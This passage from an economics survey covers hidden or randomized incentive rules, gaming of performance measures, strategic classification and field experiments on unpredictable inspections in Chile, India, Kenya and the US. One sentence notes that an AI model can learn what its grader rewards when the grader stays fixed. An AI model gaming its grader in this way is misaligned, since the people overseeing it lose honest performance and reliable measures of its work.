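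Ambiguity no longer helps the firm if the agent can randomize. Suppose the representative tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare for A or for B. Whichever formula the firm has chosen, the representative has a one-in-four chance of earning \$600. That averages \$150, or \$50 after the cost of effort, whereas preparing for both nets nothing. Dütting and colleagues prove that when agents can randomize like this, a published contract always does as well for the principal as an ambiguous one. In the example, the firm is back to paying \$400.

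Economists have argued since 1961 about whether a private coin toss protects anyone. Once the coin lands on A, the representative prepares for A alone and may again fear that only B will pay. But in many jobs the representative doesn't need a coin. One who sees twenty customers under the same unknown formula can prepare for A with ten of them and for B with the other ten. This earns an average of \$150 per customer under either formula, and the firm loses half its sales. Unstated odds are therefore most likely to help the firm when the agent has one large piece of work and cannot spread the risk over many small ones.

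### Judging work that nobody else can check

So far, the reward has depended on results that a court could verify, but in many jobs the only measure is a supervisor's opinion. An employer that pays more for a better evaluation can save money by reporting the worst one, however good the work was, and workers who expect this have no reason to try. Fining the employer whenever the worker objects does not help if the worker receives the fine, because workers would then object even to fair evaluations. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, confirms that workers make only the minimum effort if each combination of employer and worker reports leads to a fixed payment between them.

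Earlier economists suggested making the employer give any pay it withholds to an outsider, such as a charity, so that a false evaluation saves it nothing. But once the evaluation is done, the employer and the worker would both rather split that money between themselves. If they expect to do so, the employer again has a reason to lie.

Lang's alternative is to make pay random after a bad evaluation. Suppose a worker receives \$500 for any evaluation except the worst, which leads to a coin toss between \$200 and \$800. The employer pays \$500 on average either way, so it cannot save money by lying. But a worker whose utility is the square root of pay values the toss at only \$450, and will work to avoid it. In practice, the random payment might be stock options or the outcome of an uncertain arbitration. The draw should happen as soon as the reports are in, because whichever side wins will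 then refuse to renegotiate.

When workers cannot judge their own performance, the best contract takes this simple form and pays the same wage for every evaluation above the worst. When they can, the contract can compare their opinion with the employer's and use the random payment only if the two conflict. Honest reports never conflict, so nobody faces the random payment, and the employer does as well as if a court could verify performance.

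The randomness here is meant to keep the employer honest, whereas the coin toss in the two-task model is meant to balance effort between tasks. Lang's workers have only one kind of effort to supply, so they have nothing to balance. In the \$500 example, the risk gives the employer only a weak incentive to be honest. The employer neither gains nor loses by lying, so a supervisor with a grudge could give a bad evaluation without the employer losing anything.

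Employers can also create opacity by delaying their evaluations. Lang mentions a model by William Fuchs (2007) of jobs lasting several periods, in which the employer should announce its evaluation only at the end. Workers then don't learn partway through that they have already done well, so the same final reward can keep motivating them.

### Vague standards and precise rules

Contracts often use phrases such as "due diligence" or "superior materials" and leave courts to decide what they mean. The judge exercises discretion after the fact, but usually has no money at stake and so, unlike the employer, has no financial reason to favor the cheaper answer.

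Tax law shows why vagueness may be useful. It often has to distinguish between economically similar activities, such as debt and equity, or employees and independent contractors. Weisbach (2000) notes in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* that policymakers can usually move these lines but cannot abolish them. Fox and Goldin (2020) point out in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that when a line is sharp, a small change in circumstances can greatly change how the law treats someone. This gives people a reason to game the line. If a rule counted anyone who worked less than 30 hours a week as a contractor, a firm could schedule its staff for 29. A standard based on whether the worker was truly independent would not give the firm a number of hours to stay under.

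Ederer and colleagues cite Weisbach's argument that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules, and a similar argument about contracts by the law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis (2006).

A vague standard imposes its own risk premium. A firm that plans for the harshest reading may hire an employee where a contractor would have been legal, or pay a lawyer to find out whether a contractor is allowed. The comparison with an impartial judge is also limited, because a tax authority usually interprets the standard before any court does, and it may care about the revenue. Taxpayers who cannot afford to go to court are then in much the same position as a worker whose employer writes the evaluation.

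## Can agents work out a hidden rule, and what if they guess wrong?

If the employer draws a new lottery every month, the operator stays unsure of the outcome, just as watching a hundred fair coin tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next one. But in many opaque schemes, the employer chooses a formula once and hides it. People can work it out by trying things and seeing what earns a reward, or by comparing results with colleagues. In the same way, a bank can work out a regulator's secret stress-test model by facing it every year, and an AI model can learn what its grader rewards if the grader stays the same throughout training.

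Digital lenders in Kenya use secret formulas to decide who gets a loan, based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months testing one lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards. The fraudster worked out the rules, took \$30,000 in a day and vanished. Most people learn much less and may act on a wrong guess.

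### Learning by shirking

*Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) models a worker whose job has two tasks, both of which the firm needs. The firm sees whether the job as a whole succeeded, and it also has a performance measure that is more sensitive to one of the tasks, called the critical task. At first neither side knows which task that is, and the worker can find out by skipping one. A worker who skips the critical task fails the measure and loses the job, but one who skips the other task may get away with it, and then knows which task to skip in future.

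Suppose the worker earns \$300 a month, and doing both tasks costs \$200 in effort, while doing one costs \$70. A worker who does only the critical task has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice each month. Someone shirking for the first time has to guess which task is critical, so their chance is 45 percent. Suppose also that money next month is worth 80 percent as much as money now, perhaps because the job has a one-in-five chance of ending anyway.

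Doing both tasks is then worth \$100 a month, or \$500 over the life of the job. Skipping one is worth \$230 this month, plus a 45 percent chance of starting next month knowing which task is critical. The job is worth about \$821 to a worker who knows this and keeps shirking, so skipping a task now is worth about \$526 in total. The worker shirks because this is more than the \$500 from doing both tasks.

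Now suppose the firm can switch to a new measure for \$20, and the new measure is equally likely to be more sensitive to either task. If the firm has a 10 percent chance of switching at the end of each month, what the worker has learned may soon be useless. Shirking is now worth about \$489 to the worker. Doing both tasks is worth \$490, since under this contract the worker receives the whole value of the job and pays for new measures. Switching every month would also prevent shirking, but it would lower the value of doing both tasks to \$400.

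Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar next month, $p$ the chance that an informed shirker escapes notice, $y$ the value of a successful job, and $c_2$ and $c_1$ the costs of doing both tasks and one. The firm can keep the same measure forever if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(1-\frac{p}{2-p\delta}\right)(y-c_2)\;\ge\;c_2-c_1.$$

The right side is the effort the worker saves by skipping a task, which is \$130 in the example. The left side is what the worker risks by skipping it, about \$119. If $\delta$ were above about 0.82, the worker would value the job enough to do both tasks without any replacement. If it were below about 0.76, no rate of replacement would get the worker to do both.

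Li and colleagues prove that between these limits the best policy is to replace the measure with the same probability every month. If the firm only had to prevent shirking this month, it would do better to concentrate replacements in the near future, because a shirker is likely to be caught soon and cares less about later months. But once those early months had passed, shirking would become attractive because replacement would be rare. The firm faces the same problem every month, so the best probability is constant.

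The worker in this model doesn't mind risk, so self-insurance plays no part. Random replacement works by making knowledge of the measure less valuable, which requires each new measure to have a different weak point. If maintenance is easy to neglect under every measure the firm can think of, a worker who discovers this once can keep neglecting it after each replacement.

The best time to replace a measure changes if workers learn about it just by doing the job. When they learn mainly this way, Li and colleagues find that the firm should keep a measure for a set time and then replace it for certain, accepting some gaming toward the end, though they show this only for a simple class of contracts. They compare this with the U.S. Department of Labor, which kept changing its rules for recording former trainees' employment after job training centers learned to time graduations to improve their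 figures. Their example of replacing a measure before gaming starts is General Electric, which overhauled its evaluation system from time to time starting in the 1970s. But the company did so to emphasize new goals, so the example shows only that such a policy is practical.

Sometimes the firm has no other measure to switch to, because the only useful one is the output itself. It can still remove the advantage of secret knowledge by telling everyone which task is critical, though workers may then put effort into that task alone. Li and colleagues find that the firm should keep the critical task secret if workers value the job fairly highly, and reveal it at the start if they value it little. For values in between, the firm should reveal it at a random time. Workers do both tasks until then, so the firm's performance eventually falls even under the best available policy.

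### When hiding information gets more work done

In that model, secrecy helps because a worker who doesn't know which task is critical is more likely to be caught skipping one. Jehiel (2015), in *On Transparency in Organizations*, shows more generally that if a fully informed worker would do the same thing in at least two situations, then, except in special cases, the employer can do better by sometimes withholding information than by always revealing everything. Such situations exist whenever the employer's information has more dimensions than the worker's choice. For example, Jehiel's memo *Transparency in organization* considers an employer who knows both how hard a task is and how well it can monitor the work.

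A simple example shows how this can help. Suppose a worker's jobs are equally likely to be easy or hard. The firm checks easy jobs loosely, and a worker who knew a job was easy would spend 10 hours on it. It checks hard jobs closely enough that the worker would spend 12 hours on them, although each additional hour there adds three times as much to the burden. With full information, the average is 11 hours. A worker who can't tell the jobs apart gives the hard ones three times the weight and spends

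$$\frac{1\times 10 + 3\times 12}{4} = 11.5 \text{ hours}$$

on every job. The firm gets more hours, and the total burden on the worker is slightly lower, because some of the hours have moved from hard jobs to easy ones.

If the worker would spend 12 hours on easy jobs and 10 on hard ones, the same secrecy lowers the average from 11 hours to 10.5. The firm therefore has to choose which situations to leave unclear, and Jehiel's result does not mean that it should say nothing. The firm must also commit to its policy in advance. Otherwise it would be tempted to speak whenever the truth would encourage more work, and workers would learn something from its silence.

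Secrecy is less useful when workers should do different things in different situations. Suppose an operator has ten hours, and this week an hour spent on parts is worth \$30 to the firm while an hour of maintenance is worth \$10. An operator who knows this can produce \$300 of value by spending all ten hours on parts, while one who doesn't know and splits the time equally to be safe produces \$200.

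### Guessing a hidden cutoff

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as applicants to approve or reject, and people may change the information it uses so that they pass. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards without becoming more likely to repay. The usual defense is to expect this and make the rule harder to pass.

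Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens if a firm sets this higher bar and also keeps it secret. Applicants then respond to their own estimate of the rule, $\hat f$, instead of the true rule, $f$. Writing $\text{err}(f,\hat f)$ for the share of people whom the firm then classifies wrongly, Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

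$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f).$$

If this is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 600, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 40 points. The bank sets the cutoff at 640. If it announces the cutoff, only applicants with true scores of at least 600 can reach it, and all of them can, so the bank makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens if there are ten applicants at each whole-number score.

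| What applicants believe the cutoff is | What applicants with true scores of 600 to 639 do | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 640 (correct) | All raise their scores to 640 | 0 |
| 635 | Those below 635 raise their scores to 635, and the rest do nothing | 400 |
| 645 | Those at 605 or above raise their scores to 645, and the rest give up | 50 |

If these 400 applicants guess five points too low, they all stop just short of the cutoff and are rejected. Ghalme and colleagues call the group whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. They prove that everyone in it would have passed under the published rule but fails under the secret one.

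Some of these rejections may correct mistakes that the published rule would have made, but the corrections cannot outnumber those mistakes. Secrecy must therefore do more harm than good if the share of people in the enlargement set is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

The comparison changes if the bank sets the cutoff at 600 without allowing for gaming. Publishing the cutoff would let 400 unqualified applicants, with true scores from 560 to 599, raise their scores to 600 and pass. If the bank keeps it secret and everyone guesses 595, none of them pass, so the price of opacity is negative. Secrecy can therefore help when a rule ignores gaming, at least until people guess well, but it can make a rule fail badly if the rule relies on qualified people knowing what score they need.

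Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending website, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from past decisions. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still lowered it by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When they had seen 1,024, most applicants who changed their details changed them in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough to reach the cutoff.

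When applicants had few past decisions to learn from, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified ones whom a published rule would have approved. One simulated applicant would have passed without changing anything, but she had mostly seen friends rejected, changed her details, and was rejected as a result.

These applicants always did just enough to pass by their own estimates. Real people might leave a margin for error. In the bank example, applicants who guessed 635 but aimed for 645 would pass if their true scores were at least 605, and only 50 qualified people would fail. The study also treated Prosper's risk scores as correct, so it does not show how many loans would have gone bad.

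### Revealing part of the rule

A firm can also publish part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that this can improve accuracy even though it makes gaming easier, because the partial information may be enough for qualified people to pass but not for unqualified people.

Suppose a lender secretly checks one of ten habits, such as paying bills on time. A qualified applicant can improve two habits, and an unqualified applicant only one. If the lender names the habit, both pass. If it says nothing, neither is likely to pass. If it says the habit is one of two, the qualified applicant improves both and passes, while the unqualified applicant can improve only one and fails half the time. Lazear's examiner similarly announces part of the syllabus, but does so to get everyone to study, whereas the lender wants to separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

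When a rule changes over time, people may aim at old versions of it. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, and show that hiding the current rule can lead to more mistakes. If the bank's cutoff was 620 last year and is 640 now, applicants who aim for the average, 630, will be rejected even if they are well qualified.

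*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) goes further by letting the firm choose both a classifier, which it keeps secret, and a set of possible classifiers to announce. People respond to the set. This resembles the ambiguous contracts of Dütting and colleagues, except that the rule is learned from data. The firm's best choice is hard to compute because the standard methods for training a classifier work poorly or become impractical when people respond to a set of rules.

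### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested hidden and published formulas in an experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as a digital lender's app does. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. One challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or about \$10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner."

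The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then paid participants to change one habit at a time, such as the number of texts they sent, to find out how easy each was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

The researchers then compared two kinds of formula. The standard one used whichever habits best predicted income, or another trait, in ordinary weeks. The robust one was designed to predict best after people changed their habits in response to the payments. To estimate those changes, the researchers used a model in which people change a habit by $\beta/c$, where $\beta$ is what the formula pays for each unit of the habit and $c$ measures how hard the habit is to change. For income, the standard formula deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent,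 which the model predicted would reduce texting by about 11 texts a week. The robust formula deducted about 0.1 cents.

Both formulas were hidden from some participants and published to others. According to Björkegren and colleagues' (2026) online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, participants who were shown the formula saw it in plain words and had sliders to work out what they would earn. The others knew only which trait the app was meant to predict.

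People who could not see the formula tended to guess wrong. In the income challenge, they made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than usual, although the formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those who could see it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern held across all the challenges. With the formula hidden, 61 percent of the estimated changes went against what it rewarded, while 75 percent went in the rewarded direction once it was published.

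The table shows the typical gap, over all the challenges, between what the app paid and what it would ideally have paid someone with that person's real traits. (It is the square root of the average squared error.)

| Formula | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | \$3.78 | \$4.64 |
| Robust | \$3.71 | \$4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula increased the error by 23 percent. Replacing a hidden standard formula with a published robust one would increase a lender's error by 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, had about a fifth as much data on these challenges and estimated increases of 23 and 8 percent, respectively.

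Hidden formulas were the most accurate in Kenya, whereas Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy reduced accuracy. One likely reason is that the Kenyan formulas had no pass mark. Pay rose or fell a little with each call or text, so a slightly wrong guess had only a small effect. High earners also didn't need to change their habits to be identified as such, while the qualified loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' study had to raise their scores to pass.

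The experiment's conditions also favored secrecy. Nobody received a hidden formula for a trait after seeing a published one for it, and people had little time to experiment. A lender that used the same formula for years would face more people like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. Björkegren and colleagues therefore treat the measured loss from publishing as an upper limit, since a hidden formula may leak anyway.

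Many companies respond to leaks by retraining, which means fitting a new formula to recent data. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the retrained formulas never settled. Each one moved away from the habit people were faking and toward others, which they then began to fake. The average squared error swung between about 4,200 and 1,490 in the first few rounds, although each formula looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The robust formula's error was about 7. The simulated people could change their habits very easily, so real differences would probably be much smaller. Random replacement works in Li and colleagues' model because a new measure's weak point is unrelated to the old one's, but retraining lacks this independence. In the simulation, the formulas alternated between relying mostly on one habit and relying mostly on two others, so what people learned about one formula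 became useful again two rounds later.

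## What have experiments and field studies found?

The two-task model predicts that people who don't know which task will pay divide their effort more evenly than people who do. A laboratory is a good place to test this because the experimenter can control how burdensome each task is for each person. In Gallo and Meyer's laboratory experiment, participants act as employers and employees, and the employees have two tasks. The contract is either stochastic, with chance determining the reward, or deterministic, with the same expected reward.

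### What a direct test should look for

The equal expected rewards matter, since people might work harder under a lottery simply because it paid more on average. Even so, the results are easy to misread. For example, in Ederer and colleagues' model, the operator with $\lambda = 1.2$ and $r = 4$ does 0.5 units of the easier task and none of the harder one if a published contract pays 0.5 for each unit of either measure. Under the fair toss described earlier, which pays a rate of 1 on the winning measure only, the same operator does 0.231 units of the easier task and 0.186 of the harder one.

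Total effort therefore falls by about a sixth, but for an employer with a strong need for balance ($\delta = 3$), the benefit from the work rises from 0.125 to 0.197. An experimenter who recorded only total effort would miss this gain and conclude that the lottery had failed.

The most cautious participants provide the best test of the theory. At $r = 40$, the model's operator does 0.209 units of the easier task and 0.205 of the harder one, so the toss hardly affects the bonus. If a lottery led laboratory participants to divide their effort more evenly, but cautious participants divided theirs no more evenly than bold ones, self-insurance would be a poor explanation for the lottery's effect.

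Lotteries can also motivate people because many give small probabilities too much weight, which the model leaves out. A one-in-ten chance of a large reward may therefore motivate them more than a sure payment worth the same on average. A fair coin toss involves no small probability, so it is a better test of self-insurance than a lottery with a small chance of winning.

Laboratory experiments cannot easily reproduce large stakes. Participants usually play for small sums, which in the model give them little reason to balance their effort across tasks. A weak result in the laboratory might therefore understate the effect of a lottery over a year's bonus. Sessions are also short, so they provide little evidence on whether people would work out a hidden rule after months on the job.

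### When people can see the check coming

Outside the laboratory, researchers have more often studied what goes wrong under predictable schemes. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) studied American state tests from the years of the No Child Left Behind law. Each test covered some of the state's standards for what students should learn. Students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had concentrated on the skills they could expect to be tested.

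Past exam papers can work like published incentive weights, even if the state never announces any, so this study comes closer than most to the multitask problem.

It isn't an experiment, though. States may test some skills often because they matter most, and teachers would probably spend longer on those even if nobody tested them. In a better study, researchers would tell randomly chosen schools which standards were coming up, tell the other schools nothing, and then compare students from both groups on a separate test of the whole syllabus. This would also show whether unpredictability raised learning overall or only moved it from one topic to another.

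Air pollution monitoring provides stronger evidence of gaming, because the timing of the checks is unrelated to how dirty the air would otherwise have been. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles found in smoke and soot. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for highways. To save money, the agency lets many sites measure the particles every sixth day, which costs about \$21,000 a year per site, instead of every day, which costs about \$41,000. It publishes a calendar of the measurement days before each year begins.

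Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution when the monitors were off. In the areas around 1,193 sites that followed the six-day calendar, particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored one, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Hardly anything else in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle, and the gap between monitored and unmonitored days appeared only where somebody had a reason to create it. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but were not used to enforce legal limits. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed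 on the others. This suggests that polluters had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not simply shifting it to other days.

They did so mainly when the county risked exceeding the pollution limit. The gap was over 7 percent when the county's average for fine particles in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the limit for the annual average. There was no gap when recent pollution had been far below the limit. If particles at ground level varied in proportion to the satellite's measure, a month with a 7 percent gap and an official average of 14.5 would have had a true average of about 15.3.

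Some of the coordination may have come from local governments, which can warn residents about bad air and ask them to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that governments were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That is about 100 extra warnings over ten years, which can explain only a small part of the gap. Large gaps were also common in counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to choose which days to produce more.

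Zou's data can't show whether a secret schedule would have made the air cleaner, because every site followed the public calendar. If each day had only a one-in-six chance of counting and cities couldn't tell which days would count, they might stop trying altogether, like the drivers in Lazear's model when there are too few hidden police officers. The readings would at least be representative of normal air quality, and might lead to penalties that force a lasting improvement.

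In the pollution study, measuring twice as often seems to have removed most of the gaming without secrecy. Around sites that measured every third day, also on a public calendar, the average gap was less than 0.3 percent, and Zou could not distinguish it from zero. Some gaming did show up on this schedule at sites far from any daily monitor.

### Do unpredictable checks work better?

Two large experiments, in Chile and in the Indian state of Rajasthan, compared predictable with less predictable checks. Both varied when or where officials checked, but not what they checked for. Most field studies in this area do the same, though the Kenyan experiment with phone users is an exception because it hid or published the formula itself. A fish vendor who doesn't know when an inspector will come can only decide whether to break the rule, and cannot hedge against the visit by dividing effort between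 two tasks. The Chile and Rajasthan experiments are therefore evidence that unpredictability deters cheating, but they provide little evidence on whether it leads people to balance honest effort across tasks.

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular, badly overfished fish, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the ban in 2015. Their sample covered 280 street markets. Vendors travel between these markets in 106 groups, called circuits, and sell in different neighborhoods on different days. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of them on a regular schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., and the other 44 on days that varied from week to week. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a \$200 fine, about two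 weeks' earnings.

To measure sales without alerting anyone, the researchers sent people posing as ordinary shoppers on about 900 visits to stalls to try to buy hake. The table shows how much each kind of enforcement changed the share of stalls where these shoppers could buy hake in any form, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor an information campaign.

| Inspections | Change in share of stalls selling hake | Standard error |
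|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 points | 9.4 |
| High frequency | −7.0 points | 9.5 |
| Low frequency | −16.2 points | 9.0 |

Only the unpredictable inspections had a clear effect, and the difference between the two kinds is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.036$). The standard errors are large, so the exact sizes of the effects are much less certain. Sales also fell by 36 points over the month in the comparison group, so the inspections added to a large decline already under way.

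*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of police checkpoints for drunk driving in Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. The second and larger round covered 183 police stations in districts with about 30 million people. Of these stations, 123 set up checkpoints, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Each local police chief first named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then always used the best of the three, while others moved among all three in a random order set by the researchers. The checkpoints operated from 7 to 10 p.m., on one to three nights a week.

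Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Nearly all of the reduction came from stations that moved their checkpoints, where accidents fell by 29 percent and deaths by 30 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between the two kinds is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives the 17 and 25 percent reductions as the effect of moving checkpoints alone, but its detailed results give them for both kinds combined.

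Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the campaign prevented about 70 deaths. But daytime accidents increased where the checkpoints moved, possibly because some people started drinking earlier, since they could meet a checkpoint on any road in the evening. With day and night combined, the campaign had no significant effect on accidents, so the nighttime result alone may somewhat overstate the benefit.

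Moving a checkpoint keeps drivers from knowing where it will be, but it also takes the police to roads they would otherwise never have checked. A published timetable covering the same three roads would have had only the second effect. No station used one, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from surprise. The Chilean trial has a similar weakness. Each circuit had the same number of inspections per week whether or not its schedule was predictable, but inspectors on a regular schedule tended to return to the same market and skip the circuit's other markets.

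The Chilean fisheries service found unpredictable inspections harder to organize and more expensive, because it had to keep inspectors on call for longer. A full comparison would have included what the service could have achieved by spending the same money on more inspections in more markets, with the dates published.

### How offenders adapted

People who face checks learn from them, as both experiments showed. In Rajasthan, police had chosen the fixed checkpoints as the best places to find drunk drivers, but after the first two weeks they caught slightly fewer there than at the moving checkpoints. The number caught at fixed checkpoints fell as the number of past checks rose, which didn't happen at the moving ones. Drivers had apparently noticed where the police were and taken another road.

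Some of the fish vendors did much the same. They tended to sell more hake on weekdays and in markets where they had not met an inspector, and were more likely to close their stalls in places where they had. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit.

Vendors also learned how to pass inspections while still selling hake. Some kept it in a cooler at the back and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it legally in August and frozen it, and inspectors seldom punished them. This claim was mostly false. Stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to be selling "frozen" fish, and many vendors assured the undercover shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks.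 In markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected circuit, the shoppers found no vendors using them.

In the model that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak use to explain this, a vendor gains $v$ by selling hake for a day and pays a fine of $\Omega$ if caught. The vendor believes that the chance of an inspection is $\hat\theta$. Hiding the fish costs $c$ in lost custom and effort, and gives the vendor a chance $g$ of escaping the fine during an inspection. The expected gain from selling openly is

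$$v - \Omega\hat\theta,$$

and the expected gain from selling hidden fish is

$$v - \Omega\hat\theta(1-g) - c.$$

Suppose a day's sales are worth \$20, the fine is \$200, hiding the fish costs \$5, and the vendor expects an inspection one day in four. Selling openly then loses \$30 a day on average. Selling hidden fish loses \$10 a day if hiding works only half the time, but gains \$5 a day if the vendor has learned where inspectors never look and can escape 80 percent of the time. After each inspection, the vendor expects more of them, which discourages selling, but also learns how to escape, which encourages it.

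The vendor in this model doesn't mind risk, so an unpredictable schedule helps only because the vendor can't count on any market going uninspected. The model also explains how frequent inspections might backfire. In the Chilean trial, circuits inspected several times a week sold more hake than those inspected once, by 9.2 points, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.28$). The claim that fewer inspections worked better therefore rests more on the model than on the data.

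In Rajasthan, nighttime accidents fell further as the number of moving checkpoints per week rose, so more frequent checks seem to have helped. One likely reason for the difference from the vendor inspections is that practice doesn't help a drunk driver beat a breathalyzer. If so, frequent checks are safer when the test itself is hard to fool. When an inspector always looks in the same places, vendors learn from every visit, even if the dates are unpredictable.

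Both studies also suggest that spreading checks isn't always the best long-run policy. In the Chilean model, once vendors know the true chance of an inspection, an unpredictable schedule is best only if there are enough inspectors to deter sales in both markets. If there are too few, the inspectors should concentrate on one market and give up on the other. Lazear reached the same conclusion about police patrols.

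Banerjee and colleagues reach a similar result by fitting a learning model to the behavior of drivers in Rajasthan. These drivers had hardly ever seen a checkpoint before the campaign, and surveyors saw only seven checkpoints in 925 nights of observation at stations outside the program. According to the model, the best single campaign for such drivers would last 82 days and put 35 percent of the checkpoints on the most popular road, close to an even spread over three roads. The campaign has to be long to convince drivers that the police are checking everywhere.

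If the police ran such campaigns regularly, drivers would learn roughly what to expect. In simulations, the best campaign would then last only 21 days, with 75 percent of the checkpoints on the most popular road as a show of force, and announcing its start would stop drunk driving altogether. This approach is closer to the Belgian practice of publicizing radar checks than to random patrols. The results depend on the model's assumptions about how drivers think, but they are a reason not to treat the success of a three-month surprise campaign as proof that permanent unpredictability would work.

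The Chilean trial also tested a public information campaign, which didn't rely on surprise. In randomly chosen areas, the fisheries service put up posters, handed out flyers and sent letters asking people not to buy hake in September. This reduced the share of stalls selling it by about 13 percentage points, roughly as much as inspections did on average, although neither estimate is precise. Vendors facing only this campaign didn't hide or "freeze" their fish, since doing so wouldn't have won back customers who no longer wanted it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak judged the campaign almost as cost-effective as inspections, and the Chilean government later chose to expand it. Where a principal can make gaming less profitable in this way, it has less need to make its scheme unpredictable.

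### When officials choose better than chance

Offenders could not predict the checks in Chile and Rajasthan, but the authorities had already decided which kinds of places were worth checking. If the targets are also chosen at random, the authorities can't use what they know about who is likely to offend. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, measured how much is lost this way, using pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

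The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary. The state's pollution board continued to inspect one group of plants as it saw fit. It inspected the other group about twice as often, and the researchers required it to allocate the extra inspections at random so that officials could not choose which firms to visit. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly.

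To explain this, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the board normally chooses which plants to inspect. When the board made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten inspections. In simulations, an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as one chosen at random.

The board's penalties help explain the difference. An earlier version of the study, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2014, used records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the board and found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. The average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with random visits as in the other group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

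Suppose that only one plant in 20 pollutes badly enough for the board to punish it. A hundred random inspections will find about five such plants, while a hundred inspections chosen by officials who know the industry might find 15. The owner of a plant that is slightly over the limit has little to fear from either kind of inspection. Making inspections more likely or harder to predict does not deter violations if they have no consequences. The fish vendors in Chile, by contrast, stood to lose two weeks' earnings.

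This is evidence against choosing inspection targets at random when officials have useful knowledge. It isn't evidence for predictable inspections, because the experiment didn't compare announced visits with surprise ones, and an official who picks a plant on suspicion can still arrive without warning. A regulator could therefore let its staff decide which plants to visit most often but draw the dates at random, to use their judgment without giving a dirty plant time to prepare.

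Discretion would lose some of its advantage if plants learned what made officials suspicious, just as vendors learned where inspectors looked. How well it works also depends on what officials know. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, even though its choices were much better than chance, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

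## Should a regulator publish the model it grades banks with?

The U.S. Federal Reserve grades the country's largest banks with models that it used to keep largely secret. It now publishes them, after years of complaints from the banks and over the objections of one of its governors. The dispute is about whether a bank that can't see the model behaves more prudently or just more timidly.

### How the test sets a bank's capital

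A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. Losses reduce it first, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse year. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Fed to test whether large banks had enough capital. In this stress test, the Fed assumes a severe recession and uses models to project each bank's losses and income. Banking Dive reports that the 2025 test covered 22 banks and assumed a 33 percent fall in house prices.

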